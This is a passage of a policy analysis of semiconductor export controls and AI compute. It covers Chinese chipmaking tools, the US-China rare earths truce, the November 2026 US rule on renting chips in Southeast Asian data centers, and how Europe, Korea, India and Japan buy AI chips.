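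In early December Huawei told potential buyers of its Ascend 960DT to find their own HBM. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* that the company's researchers are due to present a custom design in February 2027 with a connection twice as wide as the coming industry standard. Presenting a design does not show that it can be manufactured at scale, and this one depends on bonding five whole wafers together, which is hard to do without losing many of the chips.

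### Do the controls make China self-sufficient sooner?

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says limits on sales only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but some evidence supports him. Chinese factories bought about 10 percent of their equipment from Chinese firms around 2022 and 35 percent in 2025. The Chinese company Naura is now the world's fifth-largest toolmaker.

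Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries, high-speed rail and drones without comparable American controls, and that Beijing's drive for self-reliance long predates the chip rules. China set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before BIS's first broad controls. Feith argues that looser controls would help China become self-sufficient, because they would give Chinese firms tools and know-how as well as time.

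Both accounts can be right, because they are about different people. Officials in Beijing always wanted domestic tools, but SMIC's engineers had little reason to buy them until the controls restricted better imports. Once a Chinese toolmaker's machines are running in a working factory, it can find and fix faults that demonstrations don't reveal. The controls therefore probably did speed up Chinese toolmakers, even though they didn't create Beijing's ambition.

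Relaxing the controls now would not necessarily slow China down, because since the end of 2025 Chinese factories adding capacity have had to buy at least half their equipment domestically, whatever Washington allows.

Chinese toolmakers have also made the least progress on the tools China needs most. In July 2026 a source told Reuters that the state-owned company Aishengna had begun making immersion DUV machines. Potkin reports in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* that the company planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML ships about 130 a year. If Aishengna meets both targets and every machine works, China will have about 25 domestic machines by the end of 2027, or 7 percent of the 343 it relies on now. The Financial Times compared an earlier prototype from the same engineers to a 2008 ASML model.

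A Chinese EUV machine is further off. A prototype in Shenzhen generates EUV light but, at last report, had not printed a chip. One of the Chinese teams working on light sources has reached about 100 watts, compared with 600 in ASML's machines. Beijing wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people involved told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

Tools remain the limit for now, and the allies have the most influence through servicing them. Aishengna can't quickly replace 343 machines if they break down. But Chinese factories have been preparing for a cutoff with independent engineers and gray-market parts, and the threat will weaken with every domestic machine that works. Anyone who expects AI to change the balance of power before 2030 has good reason to use that influence soon. The longer-term case is less clear, because a servicing ban would give Chinese factories their strongest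 reason yet to put up with Aishengna's faults.

### Making the chips in Arizona

The United States made almost none of the world's most advanced processors in 2022. The Biden administration set a goal of raising that share to about 20 percent by 2030. In a 2024 industry forecast, the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group projected that the American share of capacity for processors below 10 nanometers would reach 28 percent by 2032.

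TSMC's first Arizona factory began making 4-nanometer chips in volume in late 2024. In March 2025 the company raised its planned investment in the state to $165 billion, for six factories, two packaging plants and a research center. That October it showed the first Blackwell wafer made there. C.C. Wei has said that about 30 percent of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometer and more advanced chips will be in Arizona once the whole project is finished, which will take years.

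By the time TSMC's Arizona factory could make Nvidia's Blackwell chips, Nvidia was preparing to move on to Rubin, which uses a 3-nanometer process that TSMC planned to bring to Arizona in 2027. Intel makes a more advanced generation of chips in Arizona, but mainly for its own processors. The United States can therefore make AI chips, but they are a generation old and still depend largely on packaging in Taiwan.

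These factories need tools from ASML and Tokyo Electron as much as SMIC does. A machine denied to China could in principle go to Arizona, just as a denied chip could go to an American cluster. ASML raised its 2026 forecast even as China's share of its sales fell, so it clearly has other buyers. The benefit to Arizona is probably small, though, because TSMC can order its machines long before a factory is ready for them. Denying tools to China therefore helps the domestic buildout mostly by keeping Chinese output low, and does little to raise American output.

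### Rare earths and the truce

China has its own near-monopolies. It refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals used in strong magnets for motors, fans, hard drives and the moving parts of lithography machines. In April 2025, during a fight over tariffs, it began requiring export licenses for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them, and carmakers soon ran short of parts.

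On September 30, 2025, BIS published its affiliates rule, which automatically extends the restrictions on Entity List firms to any company at least half owned by them. The rule partly closed the gap for new subsidiaries that Harris and Harris had criticized.

Beijing responded nine days later by adding five more rare earths to its export controls. It also claimed authority over foreign-made goods containing even small amounts of Chinese material, much as the foreign direct product rule does for American technology. It would review export requests case by case if they involved 14-nanometer or more advanced chips, or the tools to make them. China could thus have delayed ASML's and TSMC's production for American customers without blocking any shipments to the United States. The controls also affected European companies, although their governments had not written the affiliates rule.

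Trump and Xi Jinping settled the dispute in South Korea on October 30. China suspended its October controls for a year but kept the April licensing system. It also suspended its ban on selling gallium and germanium to the United States until late November 2026. BIS suspended the affiliates rule from November 10, 2025, to November 9, 2026. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) estimated this would spare exporters 245 license applications. That figure understates the effect because sellers who expect a refusal often don't apply.

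Feith says the suspension reopened a basic way around the Entity List. It is also the clearest case so far of retaliation weakening export denial, because China could stop American factories and Washington gave up a control it had just adopted. Data centers' needs were one reason for the retreat, but probably not the main one, since carmakers and weapons makers felt the shortage first.

In the same notice, BIS scheduled the affiliates rule to return on November 10, 2026, unless the government extended the suspension. Trump and Xi met again in September, while Senate Democrats pressed the president over his dealings with China (Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026)). On November 18, Reiners still described Trump as trying to stay on good terms with Xi and treated Chinese retaliation over tools as a future danger, which suggests the truce had survived its first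 deadline in some form. The MATCH Act and BIS's new limits on what foreign factories can make for Chinese designers both strain the truce.

### What American data centers buy from China

Data center builders depend on China for gallium and germanium, though rare earths get most of the attention. China produces nearly all the world's raw gallium, which is used in efficient power electronics, and much of its germanium, which is used in optical fiber. The quantities needed are small enough to stockpile, and other countries could produce more of both within a few years.

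Batteries are harder to replace. Data centers use them for backup power and increasingly to smooth sudden swings in demand from large training runs. China makes more than three-quarters of the world's lithium-ion batteries. Its suspended October controls also covered some advanced batteries and the graphite inside them.

The United States can also get transformers from Mexico and South Korea, so a Chinese embargo would lengthen an already long wait but not stop construction. Feith's list of Chinese equipment in American sites also includes power inverters, servers and optical transceivers, the devices that connect machines in a cluster by fiber.

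Feith wants the Commerce Department to use its powers over foreign technology to protect the buildout from such equipment. That would make sabotage harder and give Beijing less leverage. But until other suppliers can fill the orders, an American ban on these parts would delay the same projects that a Chinese embargo would.

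## Southeast Asia and the November 2026 rule on rented chips

Until November 2026, a company headquartered in China could rent chips in Malaysia that it could not buy there. If ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, wanted Nvidia's Blackwell chips for its own data center in Malaysia, the seller needed a license, which BIS would normally refuse. But a Malaysian company could import the same chips without a license and rent them to ByteDance over a network.

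This was legal because BIS had decided that its export rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud. It took that position in a January 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The chip controls of 2022 and 2023 restricted who could receive a chip but did not change that position. By 2026, chips rented abroad made up nearly a quarter of China's computing power by IFP's estimate, and about two-thirds of that overseas demand was in Southeast Asia.

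### Who owns, lends to and rents the region's data centers

Malaysia, the center of the boom, has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports that data centers and cloud computing accounted for 35 percent of all investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. The investment minister counted 117 data centers with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts.

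Much of that capacity can't exist yet. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, a SemiAnalysis report (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), puts the whole Asia-Pacific region outside China at about 15 gigawatts by the end of 2026, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States. Malaysia's figure probably includes a lot of electricity that developers have reserved for buildings they may never finish.

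In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, the economist Garcia Herrero (2026) reports that companies that built data centers for their own use hold 48 percent of working capacity in the United States but only 16 percent in Southeast Asia. The rest of Southeast Asia's capacity is colocation, in which a landlord provides the building, power and cooling, and tenants install their own servers. American private equity firms own four of the ten largest landlords, and all four were considering sales before the rule. Two others, Bridge and DayOne, hold 35 percent of the top ten's capacity and depend on China mainly through ByteDance.

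Landlords borrow most of the money from banks. Since 2023, data centers in the region have raised $48 billion in syndicated loans, which are shared among several lenders. Southeast Asian banks provided 31 percent, European banks 19 percent and Chinese banks 12 percent. Chinese banks also lend to the tenants. Fifteen Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion toward a loan to ByteDance, reportedly for data centers in the region.

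Data center landlords rarely name their tenants, so Garcia Herrero gives a range for the share of working capacity linked to China across Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. The share is 32 percent counting only known owners and tenants, and at most 63 percent, in the unlikely case that every unknown tenant is Chinese. In Malaysia and Thailand the share is above 45 percent. Even the lower estimate may overstate Chinese use, because a building with a Chinese owner can have other tenants. Either way, a rule aimed at Chinese customers was bound to affect a large part of the industry.

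### Why the rule came in November

US officials had worried about rented chips for years, and Wiley calls the rule "long-awaited". A smuggling scandal probably explains its timing.

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through its subsidiaries in the region, according to Ang's *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (2026). The company denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with American inspections. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024, and the case later moved to the Justice Department, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). No charges were public as of December 1.

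In early November, news reports linked Megaspeed to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Scripps News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid affair, national security concerns* (2026) reported that Huang had resigned by November 12 over an affair that raised national security concerns. Nvidia reinstated him later that month, and CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed* reported that his return had increased scrutiny by Congress.

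The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule on November 15. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told reporters, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). BIS didn't explain why it hadn't written the rule. The arrangement suggests that the White House wanted the rule quickly and did not leave it to the agency whose handling of Megaspeed was in question.

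The allegations against Megaspeed concern chips that physically went to Chinese firms without the required licenses. That was already illegal, but renting chips to a Chinese company was legal. The scandal gave the administration an occasion to restrict both, and the rule has separate provisions for each.

### What the rule requires

BIS requires a license to ship advanced chips to an overseas data center if the seller knows the data center will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. A subsidiary counts if its ultimate parent is in one of those countries. The requirement applies wherever the data center is, including Japan and Finland as well as Malaysia.

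BIS still regulates the movement of chips, but the license now depends on who will use them over a network. The rule therefore controls remote access indirectly, although some accounts, including AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the research firm's findings, describe it as treating remote access as an export. If a data center takes on a large Chinese customer after its chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a license for the change of use. This applies even to an owner who had no part in the original sale, according to Morrison Foerster, and building the chips into foreign-made servers doesn't avoid the requirement.

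"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. At 15,832 TPP per H100, that comes to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

By CSIS's conversion, about 200 of Nvidia's GB300s would reach the same total. Three 72-chip servers hold more than that and draw around 420 kilowatts, while a large Malaysian campus may draw hundreds of megawatts. Garcia Herrero reasonably concludes that the threshold covers almost any AI data center that serves Chinese firms.

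The limit is also very low for training. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the diffusion rule would have controlled closed models. BIS adds up computing power across data centers that work together as one system, which makes it harder to train a large model on several smaller sites. A small installation can still run a finished model for users. Morrison Foerster names the exact counting method as a key issue for comments, which BIS will accept until January 19, 2027.

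To deal with smuggling, BIS also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this second requirement if the seller files reports. The table shows how the two requirements combine for five data centers. A Chinese customer is "large" if it puts the data center above 12 million TPP.

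| Data center | License because of the country? | License because of the customer? |
|---|---|---|
| American company in Malaysia, no large Chinese customer | No, with reports | No |
| American company in Malaysia, large Chinese customer | No, with reports | Yes |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia, no large Chinese customer | Yes | No |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia, large Chinese customer | Yes | Yes |
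| Japanese company in Japan, large Chinese customer | No | Yes |

The rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Sellers have until December 21 to complete qualifying shipments already on their way. Data centers that were already renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which is a serious threat because they have to replace their chips every few years.

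It may also reflect legal caution. BIS had told companies since 2009 that this kind of renting was outside its rules, and operators bought their chips on that understanding. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's current statements about the legal status of those earlier data centers "contestable".

#### A narrower gap

BIS will review applications to serve Chinese customers case by case. ByteDance would still face a presumption of denial if it tried to buy Blackwells for its own data center in Malaysia, so renting remains easier under the written rules. Nobody outside the government knows how many licenses BIS will grant. This discretion could help Washington in negotiations with Beijing, since it can allow more or less renting without changing the rule.

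The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online stores and social media companies use to choose what each customer sees, saying they do not pose the same national security threat. The exemption could be valuable to ByteDance, whose main business depends on such systems. It also makes enforcement harder, because the chips that run recommender systems can do other AI work. A data center that supplies only power and cooling may know little about what its tenant's servers are computing, yet BIS expects data centers to investigate their customers thoroughly.

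#### Chips designed abroad

A Chinese company that cannot buy or rent enough Nvidia chips might design its own and pay a foreign factory to make them. BIS had already told chip factories and packaging firms to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data center chip unless they could show otherwise. The November rule removes some of the ways to overcome that presumption when the designer or its parent company is in certain countries where AI chip exports require a license.

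BIS wants to stop companies from using factories in third countries to get chips they could not import. The change also affects honest chip designers in Southeast Asia. According to Garcia Herrero, TSMC and Samsung now need licenses to make chips designed in the four Southeast Asian countries as well as in China. She thinks Chinese chip design will probably suffer too. That would leave Chinese companies more dependent on SMIC, which has to divide its production capacity between AI chips and processors for phones and cars.

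### The advantage for American companies abroad

The exemption gives American cloud companies a large advantage over their local competitors. Suppose Microsoft and a Malaysian cloud company each want 10,000 GB300s for neighboring sites in Johor, the Malaysian state across the water from Singapore. Neither has Chinese customers. Microsoft can have its chips as soon as Nvidia can deliver them, provided Nvidia files the reports. The Malaysian company has to wait for a license, and so do its lenders. Even a delay of a few months could lose it a customer to Microsoft.

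The diffusion rule threatened Oracle's plans for Malaysia. Oracle can now expand there without a limit or a license for the location, while its Malaysian competitors need a license. Oracle would lose some of that advantage if it relied on Chinese customers, because the restriction on renting also applies to American companies.

Local landlords can benefit from the exemption if they replace Chinese tenants with American ones, who would bring their own chips. CSIS expected much the same under the diffusion rule. But an American company may not want its models in a building with a Chinese-linked owner, and it will probably demand a lower rent from a landlord who needs a new tenant quickly. Garcia Herrero lists American hyperscalers moving into space that Chinese tenants leave as a sign to watch for, not as something that had happened by late November.

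The exemption makes it easier for American companies to own more of the world's computing power, but it doesn't bring any of that power to the United States. If anything, it makes Johor more attractive to them, because their competitors there are now slower and some buildings may become cheaper. The November rule does not revive the diffusion rule's limits on the share of computing power a company could place abroad, and the administration now appears to count an American company's cluster as American wherever it is located.

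This raises the same worry about training frontier models as in the Emirates. Malaysia is also under pressure from China, which accounted for about 38 billion ringgit of its approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, compared with about 60 billion from the United States.

### How the governments responded

The five governments had little warning of the rule. They also had some reason to be careful, because BIS used it to threaten countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower standing in the export control system. The commerce secretary can also add countries to the list of five after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

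**Malaysia** told its data centers to comply. Its trade ministry had already begun checking with customs officials whether imported chips had since left the country. On November 24 the United States added Megaspeed and six related companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List, and the ministry told operators not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. It said Malaysia "will not allow itself to be used as a channel to circumvent export controls".

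Singapore was more defensive, since Megaspeed is headquartered there. A government spokesperson called the country "a trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their connection with Singapore to get around other countries' laws. The government was reviewing the details with American officials and asking companies how the rule would affect them.

**Thailand** publicly accepted the rule's purpose. "We don't want to be a hub for transshipment of these goods," said Kirida Bhaopichitr, the vice minister for commerce, who promised closer scrutiny of companies, especially of data centers. That scrutiny could affect much of the industry, since more than 45 percent of Thai capacity has links to China.

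**Indonesia** was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it affected their operations and investment. It had already helped with the American investigation earlier in 2026, when officials raided the office of Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary at the FBI's request and found empty server racks.

Ang's account of the first reactions doesn't include **Brazil**, the only one of the five outside Southeast Asia.

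None of the four Southeast Asian governments openly challenged Washington's right to regulate their data centers, although the rule affects them far more than the diffusion rule's caps would have affected Poland. This is partly because BIS justified the country licenses by citing the risk of smuggling. A government can easily protest at being called a second-tier ally, but protesting against a rule on smuggling may make it look as if it is protecting smugglers. The region's data centers also need American chips, and Huawei can't meet demand even in China.

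Compliance in the first weeks is weak evidence of what these governments will do in five years. They have learned that Washington can put a third of their data center business in doubt within four days. Singapore and Indonesia may also use the comment period to ask for changes. Serene Nah, who runs the Asia-Pacific business of the American data center company Digital Realty, pointed out that "it's still an interim rule."

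### Lenders and delayed business

Banks reacted faster than governments. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that banks and funds had slowed or paused lending to projects that serve ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent by November 25. Four loans totaling $7.8 billion were delayed, under extra review or short of lenders. Banks were asking for clauses on export controls before they would lend. Bloomberg reported no cancelled deals.

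The amount equals about a sixth of the syndicated loans Garcia Herrero counts for the region since 2023. Lenders have good reason to hesitate, because a data center's income comes from its tenants. If a Chinese tenant has to leave in February, the borrower may have a half-empty building and need a license to buy chips for the next customer.

In Johor, the property consultant Samuel Tan told Mustaffa that "capital has not fled the market, but has become more selective." A former manager of a Malaysian data center project was more pessimistic, saying that up to half of the region's signed future capacity might never be built. But the manager also said that operators had reserved more electricity than they needed, partly to lock in the price, and that half of it was meant for Chinese clients. Some of that capacity might therefore never have been built even without the rule.

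SemiAnalysis has the broadest count so far. By December 5 it had tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The total doesn't separate delays from cancellations, and a delayed contract may go ahead once BIS grants a license. The count also covers barely two weeks, and many tenants and landlords probably won't decide until closer to the February deadline. They also have reason to wait for the outcome of the trade truce between the United States and China, which Garcia Herrero says ends on January 10.

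SemiAnalysis expects Chinese AI companies to move training to China and keep running finished models overseas. The overseas work would stay under the low threshold only if they spread it over many small sites, because a large installation needs a license for running models as well as for training them. China also doesn't have enough of the chips that training requires. Garcia Herrero estimates that two leading Chinese chips, Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590, perform 55 to 75 percent below the H100.

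SemiAnalysis also says more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If so, Chinese companies can partly replace rented chips with these, and the rule's effect will depend heavily on whether the new country licenses reduce smuggling.

### Did the halted shipments go to American clusters?

After the rule took effect, Nvidia told partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*, published on December 1. The suspended shipments would be easier to sell elsewhere than the H20s that Washington blocked in April 2025, because American companies already buy the Blackwell servers that Malaysian customers want.

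There is no good evidence yet that the suspended chips went to the United States. Yicai Global doesn't report where they went, and a temporary suspension may mean that Nvidia is holding them until its customers get licenses. American buyers would also need data center space and power to run them.

The clearest sign of a shift is that data centers in Asia are "trying to broker" their spare computing power "into the US", according to the head of Liquid Compute, quoted in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026). If they succeed, American companies will use chips that Chinese companies used before. That would improve the ratio of American to Chinese compute by raising the first and lowering the second, but the chips would remain in Johor or Bangkok and would not add to the American buildout.

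Falling rental prices suggest that American demand did not absorb the spare capacity at once. Computing power is less interchangeable than chips in a warehouse, because a customer has to move its data, trust the operator and accept the site's distance from its users. A company training a frontier model may reject a foreign site for security reasons alone.

Even a complete transfer would be small compared with what American companies are building. The $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled business equals less than 2 percent of the $670 billion that Phillips-Robins and colleagues expected the biggest American technology companies to spend on clusters in 2026. The comparison overstates the effect, since cloud contracts also cover electricity, buildings and profit.

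In the longer term, the rule could leave more chips for the United States if Southeast Asian companies order fewer Blackwells for 2027. But American hyperscalers are allowed to install those chips in Malaysia instead.

Some Chinese customers might try to rent in the United States instead. The new BIS requirement covers overseas data centers, and Wiley notes that the rule only narrows the old position on cloud computing. A data center in Virginia could apparently still rent chips to a Chinese company without an export license. The US government could watch such a customer more closely than one renting in Johor, but the customer would use American electricity and chips that the buildout is short of.

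## How Europe, Japan, South Korea and India have responded as buyers

The diffusion rule showed friendly countries, including India and most of the EU, that Washington might ration their chips. In the nearly two years since, the most common response has been to buy more American chips, often through programs meant to make the buyer more independent.

### Buying more American chips

On October 31, 2025, NVIDIA (2025) announced that the South Korean government and several Korean companies would add more than 260,000 of its GPUs. The country then had about 65,000, according to Oninvest's *Nvidia to deploy 260,000 AI chips in South Korea, quintupling capacity*. Samsung, SK Group, Hyundai and the government were each to get 50,000, and the cloud company Naver 60,000. TrendForce estimates that the new GPUs would draw about 500 megawatts if all were GB300s. That is half as much as the first stage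 of the Abu Dhabi campus.

A year later, many of the government's chips had yet to arrive. A Korean vice minister said in November 2026 that 10,000 GPUs from a 2025 budget were in use, according to *South Korea says Nvidia issues won't affect contracted GPU supplies* (CNA, 2026). By then the government had secured computing capacity equal to about 21,000 B200s and expected the rest of its share by early 2027, according to *Gov't says Nvidia's Korea pledges remain intact despite Jensen Huang's exit* (Nam, 2026). Nam gives no delivery figures for the companies, which are due to receive four-fifths of the total.

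The Korean government met Nvidia the day after Jensen Huang resigned, and Nvidia confirmed that it would supply all 260,000 chips. But Elon Musk wrote that many of Nvidia's supply deals had been "a handshake with Jensen, not a written contract." Nvidia has since reinstated Huang, which should reduce this worry, but Korean buyers were exposed to changes in Nvidia's management as well as in US rules.

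The European Union made a bigger promise that is harder to check. In the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework on an agreement* (August 2025), the EU said it intended to buy "at least $40 billion worth of US AI chips" for its computing centers. It also planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones to keep technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". The South China Morning Post took this as a sign that Washington still expected to control where the chips ended up, even after abandoning the diffusion rule.

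The statement sets an end date of 2028 for the EU's planned energy purchases but none for its chip purchases. CNAS's *What the U.S.-EU $40 Billion Chip Deal Means* (2025) points out that the EU had no binding way to fund or allocate the chip purchases, and that the United States had not guaranteed supply. Within two weeks of the statement, President Trump threatened to restrict exports of AI chips to Europe. European companies may well spend $40 billion on American chips over time, but they might have done so without the promise.

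### Building national compute

The EU's largest project of its own is a plan for up to seven "AI gigafactories", which are data centers, not chip plants. The Commission first described the plan in February 2025 and received 77 informal proposals, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. The tender opened on July 30, 2026. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) reports that each site would have at least 100,000 advanced chips and that together they would more than double the computing power of the EU's existing network of 19 AI centers.

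The EU's plan for AI gigafactories has a headline figure of €30 billion, about €10 billion of it public. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that governments will promise to buy computing time once a site is running, but the builders must raise the money for construction themselves. The EU can promise each site at most 17 percent of the cost of its computing equipment, and participating countries must at least match the EU's contribution. So far the EU has committed only €1 billion. Another €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

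Nobody has chosen the sites yet. Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain are backing plans for the largest ones, according to *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* (Haeck, 2026). A single gigafactory with 100,000 GB300s would have held more than seven times the diffusion rule's basic cap for Greece or Portugal, so the end of the rule removed a serious obstacle for both.

Bidders have been slow to commit. In October, three weeks before the November 12 deadline, the Commission moved it to December 3 after receiving no offers, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Companies often submit large bids at the last minute, though. The organizers then extended one of the tender's two parts to February 4, 2027, to give governments time to finish their budget procedures. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of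 Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gives the new dates. The winners should start operating within 18 months of selection, so the first gigafactory is unlikely to open before the second half of 2028.

The gigafactories therefore have no operators yet to order chips. The Commission has signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to make sure the builders can get hardware. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform describes these letters as a follow-up to the trade deal. If GPUs make up 50 to 60 percent of the €30 billion, they would cost $17 billion to $21 billion. Even if all seven sites open and use only American chips, they would account for about half of the $40 billion the EU said it would spend.

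Some of the gigafactories' main customers may also be American. Open Future found that the tender allows hyperscalers to be "anchor customers", whose large early contracts make a site financially viable. Their services "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty". A site that governments support to make Europe more independent could therefore rent much of its capacity to Microsoft or Google, though bidders must present a plan to attract more European customers over time.

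#### India and Japan

India's government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, before the diffusion rule, with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years. The program subsidizes GPU rentals from private cloud companies for researchers and startups. Its first target was 10,000 GPUs, and by the end of 2025 the government counted about 38,000, nearly all of American design. That total would have fit under India's cap of 49,900 H100s but left little room for other buyers.

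Two American companies plan to spend 26 times the Indian government's IndiaAI budget in India. Google announced a $15 billion AI campus in the southern city of Visakhapatnam in October 2025, and Microsoft promised $17.5 billion for India that December. These are spending plans for the next several years, not working clusters. They will leave Google and Microsoft in control of much of India's best computing power.

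Japan also took its main steps early. In April 2024 its economy ministry approved up to ¥72.5 billion (about $470 million) in subsidies for five companies building AI clouds in Japan, and Microsoft announced a $2.9 billion investment in the country the same month. A public research supercomputer with 6,128 of Nvidia's H200s opened in January 2025. These decisions were probably made because Japan wanted AI services on its own soil and had few local companies big enough to provide them. Fear of a cap does not explain them, since Japan had unrestricted access to American chips under the diffusion rule.

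### Joining Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025, two months after China threatened to control goods containing its rare earths. Members promise to cooperate on supplies of minerals, energy and chips to depend less on China. The first countries to sign with the United States were Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Australia and Britain, according to the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026).

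India had joined the group by March 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that some in India saw it as a "club" whose members could control chokepoints in the chip supply chain, while the State Department had always presented it as mainly about AI. Nine more parties, including the European Commission on behalf of the EU, signed at a summit in Washington on June 25, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026).

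That week, nearly three dozen countries signed a separate declaration that favors pro-growth AI policies over strict regulation (MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026)). Washington was thus also using a supply-chain group to promote its views on AI law.

Pax Silica's results are modest so far. In March 2026 the State Department said it would seek $250 million for a fund to support mines, factories and infrastructure, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*. The biggest American technology companies spend that much on clusters every three or four hours, at the rate Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate for 2026. A new mine or refinery for gallium or rare earths would help protect the American buildout from Chinese retaliation, but it would take years to open.

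Membership in Pax Silica hasn't protected countries from American export controls either. Singapore was one of the first to sign, and in November 2026 BIS put it on the list of five countries that need licenses for advanced chips. The Netherlands is also a member, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, yet Congress is considering the MATCH Act over Dutch objections. Elcano argues that Europe has less bargaining power because it lacks a cohesive chip policy, even though ASML controls one of the industry's main bottlenecks.

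Countries give up little by joining Pax Silica, which helps explain why so many have joined. Membership is therefore weak evidence that they have chosen Washington over Beijing. China is setting up its own AI organization, WAICO, but as of October 23 the EU had received no formal invitation to join, according to EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026).

### Buying chips from someone else

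Critics of the diffusion rule warned that restricted buyers would turn to Huawei. There is no public evidence that the EU, Japan, South Korea or India has bought Huawei's AI chips for a government program since the rule came out. Among friendly countries, Malaysia came closest to doing so. In May 2025 its deputy communications minister announced a national AI system that would use 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips by 2026. Her office withdrew the remarks the next day, a week after BIS warned companies about using Ascend chips.

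These buyers had little chance to switch, because Huawei could not meet demand even in China. The lack of purchases therefore shows that the fear was premature, but we cannot infer from it what Poland or India would do in 2030 if Huawei had plenty of good chips to sell and Washington imposed new caps.

The alternative chips that allies have bought are Korean. Seoul-based FuriosaAI began mass production of RNGD, a chip for running trained AI models, in January 2026. *퓨리오사AI, 싱가포르 법인 설립…RNGD 아태 공략 본격화* (권, 2026) reports that Samsung SDS and LG AI Research use it in commercial services. FuriosaAI planned to make 20,000 RNGD cards in 2026 and 40,000 to 50,000 in 2027, according to *퓨리오사AI, NPU 내년 '4만장' 2배 증산…엔비디아 독점에 도전* (이, 2026).

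Another Korean company, Rebellions, agreed in September 2026 to supply racks to a Tokyo data center run by ai&, a Japanese company that rents out computing power for running AI models. Rebellions plans to start with a small batch and expand to more than 100 racks, according to 권 (2026), in *리벨리온, 日 ai&와 맞손…도쿄 데이터센터에 '리벨랙' 100대 이상 공급 추진*. This looks like an early version of the "Third Way" that CSIS worried about, in which countries build AI systems without needing American permission.

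It is a very small version, though. A server with eight RNGD cards uses about 3 kilowatts, so all 20,000 cards made in 2026 would draw roughly 7.5 megawatts, compared with 500 megawatts for South Korea's Nvidia purchase. Because RNGD is designed to save power, this comparison understates its computing ability, but not by enough to close the gap. Korean chip startups also find it hard to win customers abroad because they have little experience running their products at scale, according to *South Korean NPU startups face validation hurdle in push for global sales* (Chiang, 2026).

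The Korean government is trying to provide that experience. It plans to run AI tools for civil servants on domestic chips and compare their cost and performance with those of GPUs (한 (2026), in *[AI 고속도로] 공무원 AI도 국산 NPU로…범정부 인프라 다변화 속도*). It has also agreed with AMD to build systems that combine Korean chips with AMD's processors (Wang (2026), in *South Korea, AMD team up to integrate homegrown NPUs*), and Nvidia has agreed to connect Korean chips to its platform. Seoul is therefore adding Korean chips to American systems more than replacing those systems.

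The United States may still be able to control a Korean chip through the foreign direct product rule. Buying from Rebellions therefore protects a Japanese company better against a shortage at Nvidia than against a decision by BIS.

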